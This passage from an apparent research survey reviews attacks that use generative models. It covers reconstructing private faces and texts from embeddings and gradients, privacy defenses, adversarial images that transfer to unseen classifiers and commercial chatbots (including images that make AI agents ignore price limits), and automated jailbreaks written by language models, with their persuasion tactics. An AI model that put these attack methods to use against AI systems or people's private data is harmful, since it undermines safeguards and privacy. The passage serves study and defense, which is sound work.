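Carletti and colleagues scored the results with DreamSim, which estimates how different two pictures look to people (lower is more similar). For updates computed from 16 faces, repair reduced the DreamSim distance from 0.56 to 0.30. When the private faces came from a different collection than the attacker's, the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.37. For updates computed from 256 photographs of objects, repair with a blend of a diffusion model and a simpler network reduced the distance from 0.60 to 0.44. However, the score on LPIPS,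 an older measure of visual similarity, got slightly worse. The original face attack had already used a GAN to restore its pictures, but that GAN had not been trained on the attack's own errors, so the improvement reflects better-targeted training as well as a newer kind of generator.

### How much of a reconstruction is guesswork

A generator fills in what the trace leaves out. As a small example of how much this can achieve, let x be one feature of a face, such as nose width, scaled so that the population has mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker sees y, which is x plus random noise of variance 4. Both x and the noise follow a bell curve.

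An attacker with no prior can only take y at face value, and the average squared error is then the variance of the noise, 4. An attacker who knows how nose widths vary realizes that an extreme y is mostly noise and moves the estimate toward the average. The best estimate is y/5, which differs from the truth by four fifths of x and one fifth of the noise. Its average squared error is

(0.8)² × 1 + (0.2)² × 4 = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8

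The prior cuts the error from 4 to 0.8, but most of that accuracy would be possible without the leak. An attacker who never saw y and guessed the population average for everyone would have an error of 1, so the leak reduces the error by only 0.2, and the breach of privacy is much smaller than the drop from 4 to 0.8 suggests.

As a generator gets closer to the true distribution of faces, the error falls toward 0.8 but can't go lower. A generator that is wrong about the population does worse. For example, if it puts the average nose width at 1 instead of 0, the error rises to 1.44, and the attacker would do better to ignore the trace and guess the true average.

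To get the error below 0.8, the attacker needs more information about this particular person. Four traces of the same face, each with independent noise, would reduce the error to 0.5. Photographs of the person's siblings might help too, but a general model of faces does not include them.

The same limit applies to full images and texts. If an attacker computes a reconstruction r from a trace t of the record x, then

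I(x; r) ≤ I(x; t)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. This holds for any generator, provided that it didn't learn about the record elsewhere, for instance by training on it.

Some existing attacks are probably still well short of their limits, and a better generator could improve them considerably without any additional leak. In its strongest reported setting, the original vec2text recovered 92% of passages of 32 tokens (word pieces) exactly. Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and attack settings, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an embedding can hold enough information to recover most short passages exactly. Chen and colleagues' text generator scored only 54 on ROUGE-L even with its own surrogate's embeddings, which needed no translation.

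### Differential privacy against a diffusion model

Differential privacy puts a limit on the leak itself. A procedure M, such as training a model, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including Alice's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The guarantee covers anything that anyone later computes from the result, so a better generator cannot weaken it. Developers usually achieve it in training by shrinking any record's gradient that exceeds a set length and adding random noise. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but usually a less accurate model.

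Developers therefore want to know how little noise they can add and still protect the data. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser et al., 2024) tests this in a setting that strongly favors the attacker. The attacker chooses the model's design and picks one so simple that its gradient is a copy of the input image. After the privacy step, the attacker has that image with noise added. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in steps, so the attacker can start it at the step that matches the image's noise level and let it finish.

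They ran the attack on 5,000 test images from each of three collections and measured privacy by μ, a signal-to-noise ratio, so a lower μ means more noise. Around a μ of 20, the reconstructions began to differ from the originals but kept general features such as a person's gender. At 5 and below, the diffusion model still produced a clean picture every time, but it showed a different person or object and was no closer to the original than a randomly chosen test image.

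Reconstruction worked much better when the generator's training data resembled the private images. A diffusion model trained on general photographs could reconstruct faces, and even chest X-rays, when there was little noise, but it failed at noise levels where a better-matched model still worked. Schwethelm and colleagues also considered an attacker who has a list of 256 images and knows that the private one is among them. That attacker could usually pick it out even with heavy noise. Choosing from 256 images takes only eight bits of information, so a leak too small to reconstruct a face may still be enough to identify it from a list.

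An attacker without the original image has to work out which details of a reconstruction are real. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest generating several reconstructions from the same noisy image and trusting whatever they have in common. In their tests, the similarity between reconstructions was a good guide to their similarity to the original. The nose-width example shows why. Given y, x still has a variance of 0.8. If a generator draws a realistic value from that range, its squared error will average 1.6, because the truth and the guess each vary by 0.8. The squared difference between two such guesses will also average 1.6. Comparing reconstructions works only if the generator's prior is right, since a biased generator can make the same mistake every time. A single realistic guess is also less accurate than the cautious estimate y/5, with twice the squared error.

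### Defenses that remove information

Defenses that leave most of the information in place have often failed against newer attacks. Some face recognizers protect privacy by disguising the photograph before they process it, but they still produce an embedding that identifies the person. Against two of these, HFCF and MinusFace, MAP2V succeeded only 28.0% and 20.2% of the time, while Han and colleagues' attack succeeded 83.1% and 67.6% of the time. They left FaceTI out of this test because it takes so long to train, which makes it unclear whether the diffusion model or the trained adapter made the difference. An embedding that leaked before the new attack existed would still be exposed to it.

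Other schemes scramble the embedding itself. Han and colleagues retrained their adapter on HFCF embeddings protected with three such schemes. Against MLP-Hash, three of the four test recognizers accepted between 55% and 72% of the faces. MLP-Hash is meant to scramble each user's embedding differently, but the test used one setting for everyone, which made the attack much easier. Against PolyProtect and SlerpFace, the same three recognizers accepted between 6% and 15%. The fourth, a lightweight model for phones, accepted 50% and 79% respectively, so even these schemes may not protect every system.

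Results for gradients follow a similar pattern. One common way to compress an update is to send only its largest entries. Carletti and colleagues retrained their diffusion model on reconstructions from updates compressed this way and got a DreamSim distance of 0.30, the same as with no compression. Rounding the entries coarsely was a better defense, with a distance of 0.53. With strong random noise, the distance was 0.84, close to the 0.87 without repair. They describe retraining the repair model for compression but not for noise, so the noise may have been tested against a weaker attack. Badiya and colleagues likewise found that strong noise defeated their attack with or without the position parameters, but it also made the shared model less accurate. Shrinking the gradients without adding noise had almost no effect on the attack.

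For text, Chen and colleagues tested several published defenses, including added noise and watermarking, and found that none were effective against their attack. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, had more success by removing information before it leaves the user's device. Their system computes an embedding for each token of a prompt, averages the embeddings in groups of four, adds random noise, and sends only the result to the server. The language model there has been retrained to answer from these noisy averages, which probably lets it tolerate more noise than an ordinary search system could.

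The attacker trained a model to reconstruct prompts from clean embeddings and then applied it to the noisy ones. On invented medical cases, it recovered the patient's age 0.7% of the time, previous conditions 1.2% and current symptoms 10%. It got the patient's sex right 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In one example, it reconstructed a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis as a 28-year-old woman with asthma. The reconstructed sentences had the right structure, but the patient details were fabricated. Yoon and colleagues report that the defense also worked against stronger attackers.

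The protection greatly reduces accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 59% on the medical cases with added noise and 93% without it. Averaging over larger groups removes more information but lowers accuracy further. On a set of legal questions, increasing the group size from four to 16 reduced accuracy from 90% to 76% and the attacker's ROUGE-L score from 41 to 32. Both ROUGE-L scores overstate how much the attacker learns about the cases, because many of the legal prompts begin with the same long instruction and the attacker's model can reproduce much of it without any information about the case.

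## Adversarial images that transfer to unseen models

Reconstruction attacks extract information from a system, while other attacks only try to make it give a wrong answer. Many attackers of the second kind can neither see inside the system nor practice on it. For example, someone trying to get a picture of a banned product past a marketplace's image filter may lose their account after one or two failures. They have to develop the image on a surrogate model and rely on it also fooling the filter. A better generator would help them if its images transferred more often.

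### Attacking within a pixel budget

The classic attack starts with a photograph x, its correct label y, and a surrogate classifier f. The attacker looks for the small change δ that makes the surrogate as wrong as possible:

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Each δ_i is the change to one color value in the picture, and ε is the pixel budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each color value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

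Attackers usually solve this with projected gradient descent (PGD). It works like the pixel search against face classifiers, except that each small step raises the loss and the attacker trims any change that exceeds the budget. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 color values, so shifts that are hard to see individually can together change the classifier's answer.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs the label the attacker chose, which is much harder to get from an unseen model. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues made untargeted images with one classifier and tested them on four others. Those four had labeled all the originals correctly but got only 5% to 39% of the altered versions right. The changes were fairly large, averaging about 23 on the 0-to-255 pixel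 scale. Other models almost never gave the chosen label to targeted images made with a single classifier.

### Shared errors and private quirks

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten proposed explanations for transfer. According to one, classifiers learn patterns that predict the label but people can't see, and models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns. A 2016 study by Liu and colleagues supports a geometric explanation. The classifiers it tested had boundaries between labels in similar places, even though the direction that raised the loss fastest in one classifier was unrelated to that direction in another.

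Generative attacks rest on a related hypothesis that models trained on similar photographs make similar mistakes on unusual but realistic pictures, while their responses to unnatural noise depend more on the particulars of each model's training. If so, an attacker who makes only realistic changes to an image should find errors that other models share.

Suppose classifiers A and B both distinguish huskies from wolves, and both learned from photographs in which the wolves usually stand in snow. Adding snow to a picture of a husky raises both models' wolf scores. Each model also has a quirk of its own, a faint texture that raises only its own wolf score, and does so three times as strongly as the same amount of snow. If the attacker adds an amount c of snow and an amount a of A's texture, the scores are

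A: c + 3a
B: c

Suppose a model answers "wolf" once its score reaches 0.8, and the attacker must keep c² + a² to at most 1. An attacker with access only to the surrogate, A, can raise its score most by adding a little snow (c = 0.32) and a lot of texture (a = 0.95). This gives A a score of 3.2 but the unseen model, B, a score of only 0.32, so the attack doesn't transfer. A generator trained on photographs can't produce the texture, so an attacker who uses one can add only snow (c = 1, a = 0). This lowers A's score to 1 but raises B's to 1, so both models answer "wolf".

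The attacker can also fool B without a generator. One way is to attack several surrogates at once. With n surrogates, each with a different texture, the best mix contains

c = √(n / (n + 9))

which is 0.43 for two surrogates and reaches 0.8 at sixteen. Another way is to change the picture more. If the attacker may make a change about two and a half times as large, attacking A alone is enough. An experiment can therefore credit the generator with better transfer only if it holds both the surrogates and the size of the change fixed.

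A realistic change can also alter what the image shows. If the generator reshapes the husky's muzzle and ears, both models may label the picture "wolf" because it now shows a wolf. An automated test would count this as perfect transfer, even though the picture would not be an adversarial example.

### How generators enter the attack

One approach is to train a network to output a perturbation for a given photograph. During training, the attacker adds these perturbations to many photographs and adjusts the network to raise the surrogate's loss on the results. After training, perturbing a new photograph takes only one pass through the network. However, the network learns which patterns fool the surrogate without learning what photographs look like, so there is little reason to expect its changes to be realistic.

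In *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2023), Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion model on clean photographs paired with adversarial versions that ordinary attacks had produced on surrogates. Given a new photograph, the model generates a candidate adversarial version. The attacker limits its changes to the pixel budget and tries it on the target, repeating the process until a candidate works. With a budget of 16/255, more than 99% of untargeted attacks succeeded on three collections of small images, usually on the first try. These success rates don't measure transfer alone, because the attacker can test each candidate on the target.

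Other attackers search an existing image generator for adversarial images. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Its method, DiffAttack, runs the denoising process backward on a photograph for a quarter of the steps to get a partly noised latent version. The attacker then adjusts this latent version 30 times so that the picture it denoises into raises the surrogate's loss. An extra term in the objective keeps the layout close to the original. Another disrupts the diffusion model's attention to the object in the picture, on the theory that a model trained on so many captioned images is itself a kind of surrogate.

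Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, alter the sampling steps instead and start from pure noise rather than from a photograph. The diffusion model generates, say, a mushroom, and after each denoising step the attacker nudges the unfinished picture toward a wrong label y_a:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_{t−1})

Here x_{t−1} is the picture after the step, p_f is the surrogate's probability for the wrong label, σ_t is the noise level and s sets the strength of the nudge. The attacker wants a picture that a person recognizes as a mushroom but the classifier labels as something else. After a complete run, the attacker also adjusts the starting noise and tries again.

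### Do realistic changes transfer better?

Chen and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs with each of nine surrogates, then measured how often other classifiers still labeled them correctly. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The classifiers labeled 89.4% of the original photographs correctly. When the surrogate was VGG-19, an older image classifier, they labeled 38.2% of the DiffAttack images correctly, compared with 49.0% for the best pixel attack. DiffAttack was also stronger by 9 points with another surrogate and by less than 2 points with four more. Pixel attacks were stronger with the remaining three, by up to 7 points.

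The networks trained to output perturbations did no better than the best pixel attack, although they had a smaller budget. The strongest of them, also trained against VGG-19, reduced the other classifiers' accuracy to 50.2% on average. It was very effective against networks built like VGG-19, reducing one to 5.8%, but the vision transformers, which have a different design, stayed at 70% or above.

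DiffAttack's advantage over pixel attacks depends on how much distortion the attacker accepts. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, a combination of three pixel methods reduced accuracy to 26.2%, compared with 38.2% for DiffAttack, but its images were much noisier, with an FID of 104.5 against 63.9. When Chen and colleagues removed the restrictions that preserve the layout, DiffAttack reached 25.5% with an FID of 96.2. At a similar level of distortion, the two methods transferred about equally well. The generator probably helps more when the picture has to look natural, but testing that would require running the combined pixel attack with a smaller perturbation budget.

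Another of their tests counts against the hypothesis. They altered the caption that guides the diffusion model instead of the latent image. The resulting pictures were more natural, with an FID of 58.8 instead of 62.3, and fooled the surrogate just as often, but they transferred much less well. Other classifiers got 80.1% of them right, compared with 65.4% for the usual method. Altering the caption may simply have changed the photographs less, since the unaltered ones had the lowest FID, at 57.8.

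AdvDiff's transfer was limited too. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled three other classifiers only 15% to 21% of the time, and the pixel attack AutoAttack did better on two of the three. An untargeted version, for which any wrong label counted as success, raised the rates to between 36% and 52%. It also reduced image quality, raising FID from AdvDiff's 16.2 to 22.8, compared with 12.3 for the diffusion model's ordinary pictures.

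An older attack that searches a GAN had a worse FID, 25.4, but beat the standard AdvDiff on the same three classifiers, with rates of 30% to 35%. Those rates may overstate how well the attack transferred, because Dai and colleagues report that the GAN often drew the object named by the wrong label, and a classifier that recognizes such an object has made no mistake. A fourth classifier, BEiT, mislabeled between 69% and 82% of the images from each generative attack. The comparison doesn't show how often BEiT mislabels the generators' ordinary images, so the attacks may not have caused some of these errors.

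These generative attacks are unrestricted (they have no pixel budget), which makes them hard to compare with attacks that have one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which arises because a picture generated from noise has no original to measure the change against. Against a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, AdvDiff succeeded 92.4% of the time and AutoAttack 56.2%, with both attacks using the target's own gradients. But this kind of training prepares a model for small pixel changes, and AdvDiff is not limited to those.

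Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, compared attacks with the same budget and the same surrogate, ResNet-50. They compared ordinary PGD with DiffPGD, which passes the picture through a diffusion model during the attack. The figures are success rates averaged over four other classifiers:

| Attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Time per image |
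|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% | 76.0% | Not reported |
| DiffPGD | 55.0% | 79.0% | About 23 seconds |
| Lei and colleagues' U-ScorePGD | 63.3% | 86.2% | About 2.7 seconds |

The diffusion model added only one to three points, though it helped much more against targets that first cleaned their inputs with a diffusion model. U-ScorePGD replaces the diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy images and attacks that classifier together with ResNet-50. Lei and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model helps because of an inductive bias, a built-in tendency that a model gets from its design and training. They think this bias comes from training on noisy images, and that a model that needs much less compute can have it too.

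That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. U-ScorePGD attacks two classifiers at once, so part of its gain may come from having a second surrogate. Pairing ResNet-50 with a classifier trained on clean images would have separated the two explanations. All four targets were also closely related to ResNet-50, which makes transfer easier for every method. The small difference between PGD and DiffPGD is more useful, because that comparison adds a diffusion model without a second classifier.

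### Gains from surrogates

Chen and colleagues also ran tests that help separate the generator's contribution from that of the surrogates. They gave their attack a second surrogate and compared it with S²I-FGSM, a strong pixel attack, using the same two surrogates for both. The figures are again the accuracy of the remaining classifiers, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogates | Pixel attack, both surrogates | Diffusion attack, first surrogate only | Diffusion attack, both surrogates |
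|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 and ResNet-50 | 38.0% | 40.1% | 27.1% |
| VGG-19 and Swin-B | 34.4% | 37.8% | 27.6% |
| VGG-19 and Mixer-L | 37.5% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B | 23.9% | 38.1% | 24.0% |

Adding a second surrogate to the diffusion attack lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points. Switching from the pixel attack to the diffusion attack with the same two surrogates lowered it by 3 to 11 points in three cases and made no difference in the fourth. The second surrogate helped more on average, even though the diffusion attack had the advantage of no pixel budget. Treating the diffusion model as a surrogate, by disrupting its attention, had gained only about one point.

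Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) test transfer in face recognition with *DiffAttack*, a different method from Chen and colleagues' method of the same name. The goal is to make a recognizer accept one person's photograph as that of another, chosen person. For each pair of faces, they train a small add-on to Stable Diffusion 2.1, using three face recognizers as surrogates, and test the resulting picture on a fourth. With each recognizer set to accept about 1% of strangers, the attack succeeded 84.9% of the time on average, compared with 69.6% for the best noise-based attack.

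Using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee this result. Adv-Diffusion, an earlier attack that also uses one, succeeded 57.1% of the time on average, well below the best noise attack. On the recognizer FaceNet, Ahmadieh and Karimian's method succeeded 62.6% of the time, less often than another diffusion attack. They checked the pictures with automated measures of image quality, which can't show whether people would still recognize the original person. Some of the faces may have ended up looking like the chosen person, as with the husky that turned into a wolf.

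Surrogates have long been the more dependable way to improve transfer. In 2016, Liu and colleagues attacked several models together and, for the first time, got a large share of targeted images to transfer. Some of those images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data the researchers had never seen. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates and adjusted each one's weight based on the target's outputs. Its successful targeted attacks took three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than existing methods.

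*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that success against image classifiers rises along a predictable curve as the number of surrogates grows. This is a statistical trend, and with few surrogates the result depends heavily on which ones the attacker picks. Adding surrogates does not always require more memory. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack that drew on four surrogates but used only three at each step succeeded 45.2% of the time, the same as an attack that used all four throughout. An ordinary attack that used three at a time needed as much memory as the first attack but succeeded 40.6% of the time.

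The surrogates also have to resemble the target. Djilani and colleagues tested TREMBA, which trains a perturbation generator on surrogates and then searches its latent space using the target's outputs. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, TREMBA fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 89.6% of the time, but an adversarially trained one only 3.6% of the time. One of the strongest attacks without a generator fell from 87.4% to 2.2%.

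Surrogates that had undergone adversarial training restored some of this success. They raised the success rate of the 2022 ensemble attack from 1.3% to 12.6% against one of the most resistant models, but lowered it from 81.1% to 17.9% against the ordinary ResNet-50. This is good evidence that models trained in the same way tend to fail on the same images. An attacker who guesses wrong about the target's training loses most of the benefit.

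### Commercial models that read images

Many chatbots now accept pictures, and attackers can prepare images for them using open models as surrogates. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows targeted images that misled GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web pages. Given an altered photograph of a pizza, all three described elephants and their surroundings. These examples show that targeted transfer to recent commercial models is possible, but they don't measure how often it works. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested 24 models, including ten leading commercial ones, and reports a much higher average success rate than earlier attacks. It attributes the earlier attacks' weakness to relying only on the surrogate's final layer, which fits them too closely to that surrogate. The improvement comes from how the attacker uses the surrogate and doesn't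 depend on a more realistic image generator.

Adding surrogates also helps against commercial models, though the benefit can level off quickly. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied altered pictures that get AI agents to ignore price limits. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with one surrogate, 41% with two and 45% with the largest set. The gains probably leveled off because the surrogates were too similar. Many image-reading models process pictures with a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and two CLIP-based surrogates may be enough to find most of the errors these models share. In a preliminary test, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a standard CLIP network but 39% and 45% on two other kinds of network.

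Newer models can be harder to fool with the same attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures and their captions using one older surrogate model, then asked small commercial models whether each pair matched. An existing attack succeeded about 69% of the time on both GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on the larger GPT-5 Mini.

Images can also be used to jailbreak models, but these attacks transfer less predictably. To make a model misdescribe a picture, an attacker has to mislead the part that processes images, which may be similar across companies. A jailbreak also has to get past the model's training to refuse, which each developer does differently. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested the same attack images on 15 models. The most widely effective method, MML, largely failed on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Both were particularly vulnerable to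 another method, CSDJ, which was less effective on the open models.

Some image jailbreaks do transfer to commercial systems. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 52.3% across GPT-4o, a Gemini model and Baidu's ERNIE, as judged by another AI model. The best earlier method, IDEATOR, scored 49.4% in the same test. In *PHANTOM*'s wider comparison, IDEATOR was the least consistent attack, succeeding often on some models and seldom on others. An average over three commercial models is therefore a poor predictor of how well the same images would work on a fourth.

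## Jailbreaks written by language models

An attacker who can send messages to a target and read its replies can make a request, see how it failed and try another wording, without having to rely on transfer. People jailbroke early chatbots this way by hand, and attackers can now give the work to a language model. Some older automated attacks add meaningless strings of characters to a request, whereas a language model's messages read like ordinary writing. Filters can catch the meaningless strings because the text is so improbable, as Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*.

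### The attack loop

In the usual loop of attacker, target and judge, the attacker model starts with the forbidden goal, a description of its task and some examples of strategies that have worked. The judge scores each of the target's replies for how fully it complies and how useful it is, and the attacker uses both the reply and the score to write its next message. For example, if a request framed as part of a story fails, the attacker might rewrite it as a question from a student. The loop stops when the attacker succeeds or runs out of tries.

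Panfilov and colleagues tested four black-box attacks built on this idea. In PAIR, the attacker keeps revising one message, and the target receives each version as the start of a new conversation. TAP explores several revisions at once, drops those that have drifted from the goal and continues from the ones with the best scores. Crescendo holds a single conversation that starts with harmless questions and gradually moves toward the goal. PAP rewrites the request using persuasion techniques that work on people, such as emotional appeals.

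### More than 600 pairs of attacker and target

The attackers were 22 open-weight models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. The 29 targets included the original versions of those models and commercial models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker pursued 50 goals from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per goal. A judge that took no part in the attack checked every reply afterward. The result for each pair was the success rate of the most successful attack.

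Removing the attackers' refusals took training on about 1,500 examples of harmful requests with answers. After this training, many of the models answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it. A further round of training on ordinary instructions mostly fixed this. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test covering subjects from physics to law, changed by at most four points, but scores on a test of following instructions fell by up to 18 points for some Qwen models and hardly at all for some Llama models. The two attackers with the highest MMLU-Pro scores were among those whose instruction-following scores fell the most, so the study may slightly understate how much ability helps an attacker.

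Even so, an attacker's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The paper gives the rank correlation between the two as above 0.84 in one place and above 0.88 in another (1 would mean identical rankings). On a second set of harmful requests, tested with only the PAIR attack and fewer attacker-target pairs, the correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench for the same pairs.

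This experiment is unusually good evidence that a better generator makes stronger attacks, because many attackers, ranked on an independent measure, used the same methods on the same targets with the same number of tries. But the attackers also differ in size, age and training data, so the experiment can't show which of these differences made some better than others.

Panfilov and colleagues measured each target's vulnerability by the highest success rate any attacker reached against it. This rate declined gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose toward the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and steeply above that. They conclude that an attacker is very effective only if it is at least as capable as its target.

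The evidence about targets is weaker than the evidence about attackers. The targets that were much more capable than every attacker were all commercial models, which differ from the open ones in safety training as well as ability. The two groups' ability scores were also measured differently. Panfilov and colleagues tested the open models themselves, without letting them write out their reasoning, but took the commercial models' scores from a benchmarking website or the developers. A reasoning model such as o3 works through a question before it answers, so some of its lead may come from the test conditions.

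Four older models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, though later Llama models lost this resistance. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model against far stronger attackers. They left these four models out when they fitted the relationship between a target's ability and its vulnerability, so the close fit they report (it explains 83% of the variation) describes only the models that follow the trend.

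### The capability gap

To predict success for a particular pair, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here a and t are the attacker's and the target's MMLU-Pro scores as fractions. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target's is higher. The logit gives more weight to differences near the top of the scale. An improvement from 20% to 30% counts as 0.54, while one from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5 because it removes nearly all of the remaining errors.

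They then fit a line for each target:

logit(success) = k × gap + b

Success is the share of goals achieved within 25 tries. The slope k is how strongly success depends on the attacker's ability, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are evenly matched, which is 50% if b is zero. The median k is about 1.45, so raising the gap by one unit multiplies the odds of success by about four. In percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. When the gap was below −3.5, no attacker achieved more than 20% of its goals.

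The data don't clearly favor this logit definition of the gap. It explained 60% of the variation in success rates on average, compared with 62% for the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores and 57% for the plain difference between them. Panfilov and colleagues chose it because they expect it to work better once many models score near the top, so the choice could matter much more for stronger models than for the ones they tested.

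The fits are also weaker evidence about the gap than the formula suggests. For any single target, t is constant, so the gap changes only when the attacker does. Each line therefore shows that better attackers do better against that target, which the averages had already shown. The value of b ranges from −4.15 for the smallest Llama 2 to 2.98 for Qwen2.5-32B, whereas every target would have the same k and b if the gap alone determined success. An evenly matched attacker would achieve about 2% of its goals against the first and 95% against the second. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, b is 1.31 for the smallest model and 2.83 for the largest. A target's own training evidently matters about as much as the gap.

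The formula explains around 80% of the variation in success for several open models, but it fits other targets poorly. The worst fits are for the two smaller Llama 2 models, at 9% and 16%. It explains only 31% of the variation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% for o3, which are among the strongest targets. Every attacker was much less capable than these two, which probably left little variation for ability to explain.

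Panfilov and colleagues use a negative median b to forecast how human attackers will fare against future models, but the median in their table of individual fits is positive, at 1.23, excluding the same four Llama models. In one figure, they write the curve with the sign of b reversed, which would explain only part of the mismatch.

### Persuasion and judging

Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's MMLU-Pro scores in psychology, philosophy, health and similar subjects predicted its success better than its scores in science and mathematics. They suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion.

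That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, so every subject's score predicted success fairly well. The science scores may also have been less reliable. Removing the refusals raised Qwen2.5-32B's chemistry score by 18 points, and brief training on harmful requests is unlikely to have taught it that much chemistry. It would be more convincing to make one model more persuasive, without changing anything else about it, and see whether it wrote better jailbreaks.

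Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and changed only the judge. More capable judges agreed more closely with HarmBench's own judge, but the share of goals achieved within 25 tries hardly changed. A better judge helped only when the researchers counted just its top-ranked message for each goal, because it picked a better message. An attacker able to make all 25 tries could use a weaker judge and sort through the replies afterward. Both attackers were fairly weak, however, and a stronger one might make better use of a good judge's feedback.

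The choice of attack made more difference. PAIR beat Crescendo in 490 pairs and lost in 83, although Crescendo tended to do better against well-protected targets. Stronger attacks let an attacker succeed against targets that were further ahead of it in capability, but they left the slope of the curve almost unchanged. Crescendo had seemed more effective when it was introduced, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to its inventors' use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

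### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues tested a much simpler setup with four reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, without retraining them or removing their refusals. In each conversation, an attacker received written instructions and one of 70 harmful goals, then talked to one of nine targets for ten turns with no feedback from a judge or other help. The attackers could plan in a private scratchpad that the target never saw. Three language models rated every reply from 0 to 5, reserving 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Their average ratings closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 100 replies.

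The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%. This means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of 36 conversations between an attacker and a target produced a reply that received the top rating. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of the goals would pass the same test. The success rate for individual replies was much lower, with only 7.89% receiving the top rating even in cybercrime, the category with the highest rate.

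The targets varied widely in vulnerability. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-rated reply for 2 of the 70 goals (2.86%). The figure was 33% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 61% for GPT-4o, 71% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, without an attacker, DeepSeek-V3 was again the most vulnerable, but gave top-rated replies to only about 4% of them.

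The attackers varied almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-rated reply from at least one target for 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for only 13%. Qwen3 often told the target its plan, and sometimes mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew after a success, sometimes citing ethical concerns. The scores therefore reflect each model's willingness to attack and ability to stick to its instructions, as well as its skill.

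Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning helped by repeating part of the experiment with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker. The comparison is useful because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model. V3 drew an average harm rating of 0.89, compared with 1.85 for R1 in the main experiment, and only four of the targets' 900 replies got the top rating. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to high success rates. The averages suggest that it helps, but four in 900 replies can't be compared with R1's 90%, which is a share of goals. With nine targets and ten turns per conversation, 900 replies cover ten goals, so V3 may have achieved as many as four of them. The attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study weren't reasoning models either, and many did well with more tries and a judge's feedback.

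The attackers used flattery or tried to build rapport in 85% of their messages, claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%, and posed hypothetical situations in 66%. They took their strategies mostly from their instructions. When told only to jailbreak the target, they didn't seem able to do it. The attack therefore still depended on human expertise, but a person has to write the instructions only once.

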